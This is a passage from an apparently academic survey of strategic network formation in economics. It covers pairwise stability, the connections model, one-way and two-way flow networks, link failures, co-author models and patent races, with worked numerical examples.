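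The function is easy to find when links do not affect each other. If each link has a fixed, nonzero value to each partner, let w be the number of existing links that both partners want minus the number that at least one partner does not want. Every improving step adds a link of the first kind or removes one of the second, so it raises w by 1. If a group divides its total payoff equally, its agents agree about every change, so total payoff can serve as w and every efficient network is pairwise stable. A suitable function also exists for the Myerson value, a rule that divides the total payoff according to what agents contribute.

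Hellmann uses a condition on incentives instead. A pairwise stable network exists if links are strategic complements and a link worth having to an agent stays worth having as that agent adds more links. If agents start from the empty network, every link that forms remains attractive to both partners whatever links they or others add later. Nobody ever cuts a link, so the process must end at the latest with the complete network. The trading example violates this condition because agent 3 no longer wants the link to agent 4 after linking to agent 2.

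Agents may not find a good stable network even when one exists. If the three traders in Gilles's example started with no links and changed one link at a time, they would never leave the empty network, although a better network is also stable. Jackson and Watts's 2002 paper allows for occasional random errors in link choices, which can move agents out of such networks.

### Links of variable strength

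The trading cycle also depends on links being either present or absent. If agents can choose how much time or money to put into a link, they may settle somewhere in between. Bich and Morhaim (2020), in *On the Existence of Pairwise Stable Weighted Networks*, let the strength of each link vary from 0 to 1. Either partner can weaken a link alone, but both must agree to strengthen it. They prove that a pairwise stable network exists if small changes in strength lead to small changes in payoff, and if an agent's payoff never falls and then rises as one link gets stronger and the others stay fixed.

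The four traders show how this helps. We assume that the link 12 stays at full strength, that only 23 and 34 vary, and that a link of strength 0.7 affects payoffs as if it were in place 70 percent of the time. If 34 has strength 0.5, agent 2 gains from the link 23 as often as it loses and has no reason to change it. If 23 has strength 0.7, the link 34 brings agent 3 a gain of 7 for 30 percent of the time and a loss of 3 for the other 70 percent, which also cancel out. Agent 3 would like a stronger link with agent 2, and agent 4 would like one with agent 3, but agents 2 and 3 have nothing to gain by agreeing, so the chase between them stops.

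Two papers from 2026 extend the result to agents with limited time. In *A Unified Framework for Weighted Hypergraphic Networks and Fractional Matching*, Castera, Fixary and Laraki (2026) allow relationships among more than two agents and give every agent a budget of time to divide among its relationships. A stable network still exists under the same two conditions on payoffs. But an agent with a budget may want to cut back one relationship to strengthen another, which one-at-a-time changes don't allow. Castera and colleagues call a network fully stable if it also survives such reallocations. Fully stable networks may not exist when externalities are negative, even if payoffs are linear and there are no budgets. With budgets, they may not exist even without externalities if extra time in a relationship brings increasing returns. Castera and colleagues prove that fully stable networks exist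 in two-sided settings, such as doctors who divide their time among hospitals, if externalities are not negative, payoffs add up across relationships, and extra time never brings increasing returns.

Fixary, Castera and Laraki (2026), in *Stability and Perfection in Constrained Weighted Network Games*, ask whether stable networks survive small accidental changes in the strength of links. Because agents have limited budgets, one who accidentally spends too long on one relationship may lack time for another. The paper defines robustness tests that account for this and shows that networks passing them exist.

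### How many networks are stable

Each of these existence results needs assumptions about payoffs. In *The Expected Number of Pairwise Stable Networks*, Herings, Predtetchinski and Seel (2026) instead study payoffs with no pattern. They return to links that are either present or absent, draw each agent's payoff in each network independently at random, and calculate how many networks are pairwise stable on average.

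| Agents | Possible networks | Expected number of stable networks | Share of all networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 1.25 | 15.6% |
| 4 | 64 | 2.21 | 3.5% |
| 5 | 1,024 | 6.00 | 0.59% |
| 6 | 32,768 | 26.3 | 0.080% |
| 7 | 2,097,152 | 193.6 | 0.009% |

When payoffs are random, the expected number of stable networks among n agents grows roughly in proportion to 2^(n(n−1)/2) × (2/(n+1))^n. The first factor is the number of possible networks, and the second determines the share that is stable. As n increases, the number of stable networks tends to infinity with probability one, while their share tends to zero. Large groups therefore rarely lack a stable network.

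Herings and colleagues also prove that adding a link never raises the probability that a network is stable, and generally lowers it. With three agents, the probability of stability is 46.3 percent for the empty network, 17.6 percent for a network with one link, 7.4 percent for one with two links, and 3.7 percent for the complete network. This happens because a link requires the consent of both agents. Suppose a network gives two agents payoffs in the middle of the range, so that each has an even chance of preferring any given alternative. If they are linked, the link survives only if both want to keep it, which has probability 0.25. If they are not linked, they stay unlinked unless both want a link, so the probability that they stay unlinked is 0.75. The result assumes random payoffs, so it gives no reason to expect sparse networks wherever links are useful. For example, the four friends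 leave the empty network at once, because any two of them gain 0.2 each by linking.

### Is pairwise stability too weak?

Many economists regard pairwise stability as a weak concept, and Herings and colleagues see their result as support for this view. A theory that allows almost 200 outcomes for seven agents does not seem to predict much. Jackson accepts that a pairwise stable network may not last, because the test ignores changes to several links at once and changes made by groups of more than two agents, but he says the test often narrows the possibilities considerably.

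Both sides can cite these numbers, because only those 200 or so networks out of more than two million are stable. Results for random payoffs are also of little use in judging how precise the predictions will be in a particular model, where payoffs follow a pattern. The four friends have seven stable networks, about three times the average for random payoffs, but these have only two shapes. Neither pairwise Nash stability nor strong stability would rule out any of the seven. For the three traders, by contrast, the empty network is pairwise stable even though all of them would leave it if they could talk to one another.

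The objection is thus strongest where agents can easily change several links at once, as a handful of firms negotiating together can. It is weaker for large social networks, where few people could organise such a change. In either setting, failing the test is informative, because an agent or a pair then has an immediate reason to change the network. A network that fails it also fails pairwise Nash and strong stability, so only payments, foresight or something else outside the model could keep it in place.

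## Benefits from indirect links: positive externalities

The four friends who share news are a small case of the connections model, in which Jackson and Wolinsky worked out both the efficient and the stable networks. In its symmetric version, everyone's news is equally valuable and every link costs the same. Agent i's payoff is

u_i(g) = sum of δ^d(i, j) over all other agents j − c × (number of i's links)

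Here d(i, j) is the distance between i and j, c is the cost each partner bears for a link, and δ (delta) is the share of value, between 0 and 1, that remains after each step. In the example of the friends, δ = 0.5 and c = 0.3.

In the full model, values and costs can differ from pair to pair. Jackson describes a variant by Johnson and Gilles in which agents live along a line, and a link between two agents costs more the farther apart they are. The symmetric version leaves out such differences, but its efficient networks can be worked out completely.

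### The efficient networks

Only three networks can be efficient in the symmetric model, apart from ties at the exact thresholds:

- the complete network, if c < δ − δ²;
- a star that includes everyone, if δ − δ² < c < δ + (n − 2)δ²/2;
- the empty network, if c is higher still.

For four agents with δ = 0.5, the thresholds are 0.25 and 0.75. For twenty agents, the first stays at 0.25 and the second rises to 2.75.

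In the lowest cost range, where c is below δ − δ², every unlinked pair gains by linking, because a direct link raises the value of each partner's news from at most δ² to δ. No outsider loses from the new link. The earlier case of the four friends, with a cost of 0.2, is an example.

For higher costs, Jackson and Wolinsky use a counting argument. Take a component with m agents and k links. It needs at least m − 1 links to hold together. Each link contributes 2δ − 2c to the sum of payoffs, since both partners benefit and both pay. The remaining m(m − 1)/2 − k pairs have no direct link, so each of them contributes at most 2δ². The component is therefore worth at most

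k(2δ − 2c) + [m(m − 1) − 2k]δ²

Each link beyond the first m − 1 changes this limit by 2δ − 2c − 2δ², which is negative once c exceeds δ − δ², so the limit is then highest with m − 1 links. A star has m − 1 links and puts every unlinked pair at distance two, so its value equals the limit. Any other component with m − 1 links has at least one pair further apart, so its value is below the limit.

This shows that every component should be a star, but not how many stars there should be. A star of m agents is worth

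(m − 1)[2δ − 2c + (m − 2)δ²]

The expression in square brackets is the value per link. It rises with m because each new outer agent exchanges news with all the others through the centre, so one large star is better than two small ones. If even a star of all n agents has a negative value per link, the group is better off with no links, which gives the upper threshold.

### The stable networks

In the lowest cost range, the complete network is also the only pairwise stable one. When the cost is between δ − δ² and δ, the star is stable, but other networks can be stable too. With four agents and δ = 0.5, the circle is also stable at costs from 0.25 to 0.375, and the line from 0.375 to 0.5. Even when the star is stable, agents may not form it. Watts showed that agents who meet at random become less likely to form the star as their number grows.

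A stable network in this model never has links in two separate components. Suppose i and j are linked in one component and k and l in another. Agent i finds the link to j worth its cost. Agent k would gain more from a link to j than i does, because k would also reach i. By the same reasoning, j would gain more from a link to k than l does. So j and k would both want to link, which means the network is not stable.

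Once c exceeds δ, the star is no longer stable. A partner's own news is worth less than the link costs, so an agent keeps a link only if it also brings news from further away, or brings it by a shorter route. An agent with only one link gives its partner no access to anyone else, so the partner gains by dropping the link. Every agent in a stable network therefore has either no links or at least two. Jackson and Wolinsky say that stability rules out "loose ends".

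Every outer agent in a star is a loose end, so the star is not stable at these costs. Since only the star or the empty network can be efficient, any stable network with links is inefficient. The outer agents may value the star highly. In a star of four with δ = 0.5, an outer agent's link gives that agent a benefit of 1.0, because it leads to all three others. The link gives the centre only 0.5 and the other two outer agents 0.25 each. The centre bears the same cost for the link as the outer agent but ignores the three quarters of the total benefit of 2.0 that goes to the others.

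### Four agents at a cost of 0.55

Suppose δ = 0.5 and each partner pays 0.55 for a link. The cost is between 0.25 and 0.75, so the star is efficient. Each of its three links loses 0.1 if we count only the partners' own news. Each of the three pairs of outer agents gets a combined 0.5 from indirect contact, so the total payoff is 1.5 − 0.3 = 1.2. The centre receives 3 × (0.5 − 0.55) = −0.15, and each outer agent receives 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.25 − 0.55 = 0.45.

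The centre would rather have no links. The outer agents have a combined payoff of 1.35, from which they could compensate the centre, but the basic connections model does not include payments between agents, and whether bargaining would solve the problem is a separate question.

The empty network is stable because a first link would leave each partner 0.05 worse off. It is also the only stable network. Ruling out networks where some agent has exactly one link leaves four nonempty networks: a triangle with one agent outside it, the circle, the circle with one diagonal, and the complete network. In each of these, some agent can cut a link, saving 0.55 and losing at most 0.375 worth of news.

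Agents who started in a circle would lose all their links one at a time.

| Network | Payoffs of agents 1, 2, 3 and 4 | Sum | Next change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle {12, 23, 34, 14} | 0.15, 0.15, 0.15, 0.15 | 0.60 | 1 cuts the link to 4 and gains 0.175 |
| Line {12, 23, 34} | 0.325, 0.15, 0.15, 0.325 | 0.95 | 2 cuts the link to 1 and gains 0.05 |
| {23, 34} | 0, 0.20, −0.10, 0.20 | 0.30 | 3 cuts the link to 4 and gains 0.05 |
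| {23} | 0, −0.05, −0.05, 0 | −0.10 | 2 cuts the link to 3 and gains 0.05 |
| Empty | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | None |

The first cut benefits the group as a whole, because the circle has one link too many. With the second cut, agent 2 gains 0.05, but the other three lose 0.70 in total, and agent 1 loses its entire payoff. All four agents are better off in the line than in the empty network, so the empty network, the only stable outcome, is not even Pareto efficient.

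A fifth agent changes the result. A circle of five gives each agent 0.40 at the same δ and c, and it is stable because an agent who cut a link would lose news worth 0.5625 and save only 0.55. The circle has one more link than a star of five, but its total payoff is 2.0, compared with 2.6 for the star. Jackson and Wolinsky illustrate the same point with a tetrahedron-shaped network of sixteen agents. The empty network is still stable, so five agents who start without links would form none.

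When links are costly, those that remain in a stable network give agents alternative routes to one another. Jackson and Wolinsky also study a version of the model in which agents benefit only from others at most two links away. In that version, when the cost of a link, c, exceeds the benefit of a direct connection, δ, no agent in a stable component can disconnect two others by dropping its own links.

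### One-way flow and the wheel

The star of four fails at a link cost of 0.55 because its centre has to pay for links that mainly benefit others. Under one-sided formation, whoever wants a link can pay for it alone, so the centre can no longer block the star. Bala and Goyal analysed two models of one-sided formation, one in which news flows through a link in one direction and one in which it flows in both.

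With one-way flow, only the agent who pays for a link hears anything through it. Bala and Goyal (1996), in *Self-Organization in Communication Networks*, an early paper on this model, give the example of a scientist who reads a working paper. The reader learns what the author knows, including what the author has learned from others, and the author learns nothing from the reader. Without decay, news keeps its full value V however far it travels, and the payoff is

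u_i(g) = V × (number of other agents whose news reaches i) − c × (number of links i pays for)

A wheel is a circle in which each agent forms one link, to the next agent, at cost c. Information flows around the circle, so every agent hears from all the others by forming only one link. No network with fewer links can do this, because an agent who forms no links hears nothing. Each agent's payoff is (n − 1)V − c, and Bala and Goyal prove that the wheel is the only efficient network when this payoff is positive. When it is negative, the empty network is efficient.

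The agents may end up in other networks. When c is below V, a network is a Nash equilibrium whenever everyone hears from everyone and no link is superfluous. There are 5 such networks with three agents, 58 with four, 1,069 with five and more than 20,000 with six. Some are wasteful. For example, four agents can exchange all their news through one of them, but this takes six one-way links rather than the wheel's four, because the central agent must form a link to hear from each of the others and each of them must form one to hear from the centre.

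Bala and Goyal therefore look for strict Nash equilibria, in which any change to an agent's own links would make that agent worse off. In an ordinary Nash equilibrium, an agent may have an equally good alternative and could switch to it. Galeotti (2004), in *One-way Flow Networks*, explains how requiring strictness rules out every network except the wheel and the empty network.

Suppose agent 1 pays for links to agents 2 and 3, and each of them pays for a link to agent 1. Agent 2 could replace its link to agent 1 with a link to agent 3 and still hear from both, since agent 3 hears from agent 1. Agent 2 is indifferent between the two links, so the equilibrium is not strict. The same switch is possible whenever two agents, j and k, both pay for a link to the same agent i. Agent j can drop its link to i and link to k, who passes on everything from i. If j already has a link to k, it can drop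 the link to i and save the cost.

So in a strict equilibrium, nobody is the target of more than one link. An equilibrium with any links must connect everyone, because an agent left out could form a single link to a well-informed agent and share everything that agent hears. Since everyone hears from everyone, each agent must be the target of exactly one link, and the network is a wheel. The wheel is a strict equilibrium when c < (n − 1)V. The empty network is also a strict equilibrium when c > V, since a link to an agent without links brings only V.

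The argument relies on agents being interchangeable. As Galeotti points out, if links to agent 1 are slightly cheaper than links to others, agent 2 strictly prefers to keep its link to agent 1, and the wasteful network with a centre becomes a strict equilibrium. Differences in how much agents value news don't have this effect. A connected strict equilibrium is still a wheel if each agent pays the same price for all its links.

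How the cost of links is divided can also affect which networks are equilibria. *Formation of Circular Directed Networks with Shared Link Costs* (2026) compares its own cost-sharing rule with Bala and Goyal's. It finds a case with equal payoffs under both rules in which the only strict equilibrium is the wheel under its own rule and the empty network under Bala and Goyal's.

When both the wheel and the empty network are strict equilibria, it helps to know which one agents are likely to reach. In Bala and Goyal's 1996 paper, some agents revise their links in each period, while the others keep theirs. Those who revise choose a best response to the current network, picking at random if several are equally good. When c is below V, this process always ends in a wheel from any starting network. Seven agents can form more than four trillion different networks, yet in simulations they could reach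 a wheel in fewer than 40 periods on average.

At costs between V and 2V, the process can also end in the empty network, but it rarely did in the simulations. This happened once or twice in 2,000 runs with four agents, and never with five, six or seven. Agents who begin with no links would stay unlinked, but the simulations provide little evidence about this case because they started from randomly drawn networks.

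### Two-way flow and the centre-sponsored star

In the two-way model, both partners hear news through a link, although only one pays for it. Without decay, each agent gets a benefit of V from each other agent in its component and pays c for each link it sponsors.

A similar switch now produces a different network. Suppose i pays for a link to j, and j has another link to k. Agent i could pay for a link to k instead and reach the same people, because news flows in both directions between j and k. A strict equilibrium rules out such equally good alternatives, so an agent who receives a link can have no other links. If the network connects three or more agents, at least one of them has two or more links. That agent must pay for all of its links, and each of its partners has no other link. The result is a star whose centre pays for every link, which Bala and Goyal call a centre-sponsored star.

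In such a star, each link the centre pays for gives it only one agent's information, worth V, while an outer agent gets (n − 1)V without paying anything. The centre keeps these links only if c is below V. At higher costs, the empty network is the only strict equilibrium.

A star in which each outer agent pays for its own link to the centre looks more natural. It is a Nash equilibrium if a link costs no more than (n − 1)V, but it isn't strict, because an outer agent could link to another outer agent instead and receive the same information. Galeotti mentions laboratory tests by Falk and Kosfeld in which the predictions for one-way flow held and those for two-way flow generally failed.

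### When one-sided links are efficient

With two-way flow and no decay, any network that connects everyone with n − 1 links gives the same total payoff, n(n − 1)V − (n − 1)c. Such networks, including the centre-sponsored star, are efficient as long as c is below nV. With four agents and V = 1, the strict equilibria and efficient networks compare as follows.

| Cost of a link | One-way: strict equilibria | One-way: efficient | Two-way: strict equilibria | Two-way: efficient |
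|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Wheel | Wheel | Centre-sponsored star | Any star or line |
| 1 to 3 | Wheel, empty | Wheel | Empty | Any star or line |
| 3 to 4 | Empty | Empty | Empty | Any star or line |
| Above 4 | Empty | Empty | Empty | Empty |

When a link costs less than 1, every strict equilibrium is efficient in both models, but the externalities remain. Suppose four agents form a wheel in which agent 1 pays for a link to agent 2, 2 for a link to 3, 3 for a link to 4, and 4 for a link to 1. If agent 1 cuts its link, it loses the news of all three others, worth 3. Agent 4 loses the news of agents 2 and 3, and agent 3 loses that of agent 2. Agents 3 and 4 therefore also lose 3 in total, which agent 1 has no reason to take into account.

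Agent 1 makes the right choice anyway because the wheel is symmetric. Everyone pays for one link and hears from everyone, so each agent's payoff is a quarter of the total. Agent 1 would lose all its news by cutting its only link, so it keeps that link as long as the wheel as a whole is worth having, up to a cost of 3. When a link costs between 1 and 3, the agents still face a coordination problem, because everyone would benefit from a wheel but nobody wants to pay for the first link.

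With two-way flow, agents benefit unequally from a link. The last link that completes a star of four brings the centre 1, the new agent 3, and the other two agents 1 each. If the centre pays, it gains from the link only when the cost is below 1, although the group's total benefit is 6. As a result, no strict equilibrium is efficient when the cost is between 1 and 4, though the star in which the outer agents pay is an ordinary equilibrium for costs up to 3.

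### What decay changes

Both switching arguments assume that news does not decay as it travels. With even a little decay, news is worth more when it arrives through fewer links. In a star of four agents with δ = 0.5, an outer agent receives news worth 1.0 if it links to the centre and 0.875 if it links to another outer agent. The two links would be equally good without decay. Because decay makes outer agents strictly prefer the centre, a star in which they pay for the links can be a strict equilibrium.

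*Two-way Flow Networks with Small Decay* (De Jaegher and Kamphorst, 2010) builds on this observation. An agent who pays for a link into a group wants to reach its best-informed member, and once news decays, there is usually only one such member. This removes the indifference that had ruled out every strict equilibrium except the centre-sponsored star, so many other networks become strict equilibria. The star in which the outer agents pay for the links withstands the largest increases in link costs, because each outer agent gets all its news through the one link it pays for.

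It is less clear whether equilibrium networks must be compact. Hojman and Szeidl (2008), in *Core and periphery in networks*, find that if news decays and each further piece is worth less than the last, the only equilibrium is a star in which the outer agents pay for the links. The centre pays nothing and earns the most. De Jaegher and Kamphorst point out that this result also needs a large population and a maximum distance beyond which news doesn't travel. They drop the maximum distance and find strict equilibria in which some agents are arbitrarily far apart, if the population is large enough. Agents on the edge of such a network have little news, so with diminishing returns they have a strong reason to keep the links they pay for.

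Decay also makes the efficient networks the same three as in the connections model. Olaizola and Valenciano (2015) compare the results in *A Unifying Model of Strategic Network Formation*. In the two-way model with decay, the complete network is efficient for c up to 2(δ − δ²), the star for c between that and 2δ + (n − 2)δ², and the empty network for higher c. Both thresholds are twice those of Jackson and Wolinsky because only one partner pays for each link.

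This lets us compare how well the two rules serve the group when the total cost of a link is the same. Under two-sided formation with equal shares, the star survives as long as half the cost is at most δ, the value of an outer agent to the centre. If outer agents pay the whole cost, the star survives as long as that cost is at most δ + (n − 2)δ², the value of the link to an outer agent.

| Number of agents (δ = 0.5) | Star efficient up to a total cost of | Stable if partners split the cost, up to | Equilibrium if outer agents pay, up to |
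|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| 20 | 5.5 | 1.0 | 5.0 |

With four agents, the two rules do equally well. In larger groups, one-sided formation does much better, because most of the benefit from a link goes to the outer agent, who decides whether to form it and pays for it under this rule. The empty network is still an equilibrium under either rule if a first link costs the agent who pays for it more than δ.

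When costs are low, one-sided formation can leave out links that would benefit the group, because one agent must pay the full cost. Suppose δ = 0.5 and a link costs 0.4. Two outer agents in a star would each gain 0.25 from a direct link, so the group would be 0.1 better off with it, but neither agent will pay 0.4 for it. Under two-sided formation with the cost split equally, each would pay 0.2 and the link would form.

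Olaizola and Valenciano also combine the two models. In their version, a link that only one agent supports still carries information in both directions, but loses more of it than a link that both support. The result is the connections model if one-sided links carry nothing, and Bala and Goyal's model if they carry as much as two-sided ones. Networks that mix the two kinds of link, for example with two-sided links at the core and one-sided links at the edge, are never efficient. The efficient network is always either the empty network, or a complete network or star made entirely of one kind of link.

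With one-way flow, decay makes the wheel less attractive as it grows, because some news has to travel almost the whole way round. In a wheel of four with δ = 0.5 and V = 1, a direct link to the most distant agent raises the value of that agent's news from 0.125 to 0.5, so an agent will add one if links cost less than 0.375. Bala and Goyal's simulations show that agents in such cases may keep trying to form a wheel and never settle on a network. With three agents, the process converged at every combination of cost and decay they tried, but with nine it converged at only 76 percent. Where it converged at costs above δV, agents tended to form either several small wheels with links between them or no links at all.

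Fixary and colleagues extend the two-way model to conversations among more than two people. Links can join groups of any size and vary in strength, and news passes between groups through shared members. The payoffs still meet the conditions for their existence result, so the extended model has stable networks that survive small accidental changes.

### Agents that may fail

In all these models, the agents who pass on news are always there. Lombardi and colleagues drop this assumption in their paper of November 2026. They keep the payoffs and two-sided links of the connections model, but each agent survives only with probability p, independently of the others. Agent i's payoff is then

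u_i(g) = expected sum of δ^d(i, j) over surviving agents j − c × (number of i's links)

The distance d(i, j) is measured in the network that remains after the failures. An agent that fails gets no benefit but has still paid for its links. If p = 1, this is the original model.

Much of the paper concerns complete multipartite networks, in which agents are divided into cells and two agents are linked if and only if they are in different cells. The star has one cell for the centre and another for everyone else. In the complete network each agent has its own cell, and in the empty network all agents share one. The circle of four agents is also complete multipartite, with agents 1 and 3 in one cell and agents 2 and 4 in the other.

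These networks make the effect of failures easy to calculate. An agent in a cell of size a has n − a links, and its payoff is

(n − a)(p²δ − c) + (a − 1)p²δ²[1 − (1 − p)^(n − a)]

A direct contact is useful only if both partners survive, which happens with probability p². Two survivors in the same cell can exchange news at distance two if at least one agent outside the cell also survives. The term in square brackets is the probability that this happens, and it rises quickly with the number of agents outside the cell.

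With four agents, δ = 0.5 and p = 0.8, the results of Lombardi and colleagues give the following cost ranges.

| Network | Efficient at costs of | Pairwise stable at costs of |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | up to 0.166 | up to 0.166 |
| Circle | 0.166 to 0.243 | 0.166 to 0.294 |
| Star | 0.243 to 0.448 | 0.192 to 0.320 |
| Empty | from 0.448 | from 0.320 |

The circle is never efficient without failures, but it is efficient here because each pair of opposite agents has two possible go-betweens instead of one. At a cost of 0.2, its expected total payoff is 1.57, compared with 1.49 for the star and 1.44 for the complete network.

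At every link cost up to 0.32, an efficient network is stable, though an inferior one may be too. Between 0.32 and 0.448, no efficient network is stable. The star is still best for the group, but its centre gets only p²δ = 0.32 from each link and will not pay more than that. Lombardi and colleagues prove that such a range exists for three or more agents and any survival probability between 0 and 1.

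In the example, this range is narrower because agents may fail. If every agent were certain to survive, it would run from 0.5 to 0.75, about twice as wide. News that passes through the centre arrives only if three agents survive, whereas direct news requires only two, so a higher risk of failure reduces the benefit to outsiders faster than the benefit to the partners.

In larger groups, more networks appear between the complete network and the star. Once costs are too high for the complete network, it is best to remove as many links as possible without taking two from the same agent. If the number of agents is even, each agent then lacks exactly one link. Lombardi and colleagues computed the best complete multipartite networks, in which agents are linked to everyone outside their own cell, for 30 agents with δ = 0.5 and p = 0.1. As the cost rises, the cells grow from single agents to pairs,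 then to threes, and eventually to two cells of 15. After that, one cell shrinks to a single agent, who is the centre of a star.

Searching only this family can miss the best network, though never with four agents. With five or six agents, it can miss the best network for about a fifth of the combinations of p and δ, those in which agents are fairly reliable and news keeps much of its value. With five agents, only the circle can do better than every network in the family, and it is not complete multipartite at that size.

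Choosing the best network also requires a correct estimate of p. With 30 agents, δ = 0.5 and a cost of 0.08, a planner who expects 90 percent of agents to survive builds the complete network. If only 30 percent survive, that network's total payoff is far below zero. A planner who expects 30 percent to survive when 90 percent do builds 81 links instead of 435 and loses 31 percent of the achievable payoff. Lombardi and colleagues prove that underestimating survival never leaves the group worse off than having no network.

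When agents form links themselves, at least one stable network exists at every link cost. The proof uses networks with cells of equal size, plus one smaller cell if the agents don't divide evenly. As the cell size increases, the cost range in which one such network is stable meets or overlaps the range of the next, so together the ranges cover every cost. Networks with other divisions into cells may never be stable. With six agents, δ = 0.5 and p = 0.1, for example, a network with one cell of three and three single agents is unstable at every cost. Whenever links are expensive enough to keep the three agents in the large cell from linking to each other, some agent outside it wants to cut a link.

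## Shared time, rivalry, lost rents and contagion: negative externalities

In the connections model, a new link never harms outsiders, but in other settings it can. Researchers have limited working hours, so when one takes on a new partner, the existing partners may get less time. When only one firm can win a patent, a link that helps one firm can reduce its rivals' chances. A new link can also take business away from an intermediary or expose agents to failures that start far away in the network.

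### Researchers with limited time

Jackson and Wolinsky followed the connections model with a model of co-authors. Each researcher has one unit of time and divides it equally among joint projects, so an agent with degree d_i spends 1/d_i on each. The payoff is

u_i(g) = sum of [1/d_i + 1/d_j + 1/(d_i d_j)] over all of i's partners j

The first two terms are the time each partner puts into the project. The third is a synergy, which is larger when both spend more time on it. A researcher without partners gets zero, and links have no direct cost. For an agent with at least one partner, the formula simplifies to

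u_i(g) = 1 + (1 + 1/d_i) × (sum of 1/d_j over all of i's partners j)

The 1 stands for the agent's own time, which has the same total however the agent divides it. The sum is the time the agent receives from partners. A new partner adds to that time, and the agent loses only some synergy with its old partners. The old partners lose that synergy and also part of the agent's time.

With four researchers, two separate pairs give everyone a payoff of 3. The pairs don't last.

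| Network | Payoffs of agents 1, 2, 3 and 4 | Sum | Next change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs {12, 34} | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 12 | 2 and 3 link and gain 0.25 each |
| Line {12, 23, 34} | 2, 3.25, 3.25, 2 | 10.5 | 1 and 4 link and gain 0.5 each |
| Circle {12, 23, 34, 14} | 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5 | 10 | 1 and 3 link and gain 0.28 each |
| Circle with the link 13 | 2.78, 2, 2.78, 2 | 9.56 | 2 and 4 link and gain 0.33 each |
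| Complete | 2.33, 2.33, 2.33, 2.33 | 9.33 | None |

The first new link brings agents 2 and 3 a small gain and lowers their old partners' payoffs by 1 each. Agents 1 and 4 cannot retaliate by cutting a link, because each has only one and would be left with nothing. They can link to each other, which lowers the payoffs of agents 2 and 3 by 0.75 each. Every link in the sequence benefits both agents who form it, yet all four end up with 2.33 instead of 3. The complete network is stable because an agent who cut a link would drop to 2. With four agents, no other network is stable.

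Separate pairs are efficient for any even number of researchers. The sum of payoffs counts each researcher's time once for the researcher and once for the researcher's partners. With n researchers, time therefore contributes at most 2n, and extra links cannot raise this. The synergy terms add up to at most n, and they reach n only when everyone has exactly one partner.

The stable networks follow from a condition on new links. Agent i gains from a link to agent j exactly when

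(d_i + 2)/(d_j + 1) > average of 1/d_k over i's current partners k

The right-hand side is never above 1, and the left-hand side is above 1 whenever j has no more links than i. Agent i therefore wants to work with any such j, so two agents with the same number of links always want to work together. Jackson and Wolinsky conclude that a stable network consists of separate groups of different sizes, with all members of a group linked to each other.

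Groups stay separate only if their sizes differ so much that members of the smaller group consider members of the larger one too busy to be worth linking to. With six researchers, a group of four and a separate pair form a stable network. Each member of the pair gets a payoff of 3, which would fall to 2.875 after linking to someone in the larger group. In general, the larger group needs at least as many members as the square of the smaller group's size. Jackson and Wolinsky require strictly more than the square, but this example shows that exactly the square is enough.

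Buechel and Hellmann report that every pairwise stable network in this model is over-connected, which means that removing some links would raise the sum of payoffs. The loss is limited, however, because each member of a group of m researchers gets 2 + 1/(m − 1). Even in a very large group, this is more than two thirds of the 3 that each researcher in a pair gets.

### Payoffs that depend on degrees

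A co-author's payoff depends only on how many links the agent and its partners have. Goyal and Joshi (2006), in *Unequal connections*, study two broader families of payoffs that also depend only on degrees. They call the first "playing the field":

u_i(g) = F(d_i, D_−i) − c·d_i

Here D_−i is the sum of the other agents' degrees after removing i and its links. Agent i's payoff depends on how many links the others have among themselves, but not on who has them, and all potential partners are equally good.

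In the second family, "local spillovers", the identity of partners matters:

u_i(g) = f₁(d_i) + sum of f₂(d_j) over i's partners + sum of f₃(d_j) over all other agents − c·d_i

The function f₂ gives the effect of a partner's links, and f₃ gives the effect of a non-partner's links. This form naturally applies to trade agreements, since access to a partner's market is worth less when more foreign exporters have it. The co-author payoff does not quite fit this form, because it multiplies a term for the agent's own degree by a term for its partners' degrees instead of adding the two.

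Outsiders can gain or lose under either form. In the public-good example, where linked agents share know-how and everyone enjoys the output, payoffs have the second form and externalities are positive. Hellmann gives a "playing the field" example in which other agents' links make an agent's own links more valuable.

Goyal and Joshi show that some of these models have stable networks in which every agent has the same number of links. Others have stable networks with a dominant group, whose members all link to one another while everyone else has no links. Such a group can form when each link an agent has makes the next one more worthwhile. Agents who start out identical may then end up with very different payoffs.

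### The patent race

Goyal and Joshi's patent race belongs to the first family. Firms form research partnerships, and each partnership speeds up the work of both partners. A firm with d_i partners makes its discovery after a random time, at an average rate of d_i per period. The first firm to succeed wins a patent worth 1, and firms discount the future at rate ρ. If D is the sum of all degrees, the probability density that firm i wins at time t is d_i × e^(−Dt). Discounting this and adding it up over all times gives the payoff

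u_i(g) = d_i/(ρ + D) − c·d_i

When two of a firm's rivals form another partnership, D rises by 2 and the firm's expected prize falls. All payoffs sum to D/(ρ + D) − cD, which depends on the number of links but not on their arrangement.

For four firms with ρ = 1 and c = 0.03, the payoffs are as follows.

| Network | Payoffs of firms 1, 2, 3 and 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs {12, 34} | 0.170, 0.170, 0.170, 0.170 | 0.680 |
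| Line {12, 23, 34} | 0.113, 0.226, 0.226, 0.113 | 0.677 |
| Circle {12, 23, 34, 14} | 0.162, 0.162, 0.162, 0.162 | 0.649 |
| Circle with the link 13 | 0.183, 0.122, 0.183, 0.122 | 0.609 |
| Complete | 0.141, 0.141, 0.141, 0.141 | 0.563 |

Two links are efficient. A third link, between firms 2 and 3, brings the discovery forward and raises the expected value of the patent from 0.800 to 0.857. This gain of 0.057 is slightly less than the 0.06 that the two firms pay for the link. But their joint share of that value rises from 0.400 to 0.571, mostly at the expense of firms 1 and 4, so they form the link and the total payoff falls.

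The remaining links also benefit the firms that form them. At this cost the complete network is the only stable one, and its total payoff is 17 percent below the efficient level. Buechel and Hellmann use this model to illustrate their theorem relating negative externalities to link density.

In the co-author model, a researcher suffers only when a partner takes on more work, whereas in the patent race a new partnership harms every other firm, including those with no links to either partner.

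### Partners who help and rivals who crowd

Many settings combine cooperation between partners with competition among everyone. Hiller (2020), in *A Simple Model of Network Formation with Congestion Effects*, applies such a model to firms that share research and to criminals who share know-how. Firms compete for customers, and criminals for opportunities. Agents choose their links and also an effort level x_i, and their payoff is

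u_i = αx_i − ½(β + γ)x_i² + λx_i × (partners' total effort) − γx_i × (all other agents' total effort) − κ·d_i

A partner's effort helps at rate λ, while everyone's effort, including a partner's, causes congestion at rate γ. Each link costs κ. Hiller assumes that λ is at least γ, so partners do not harm each other on balance.

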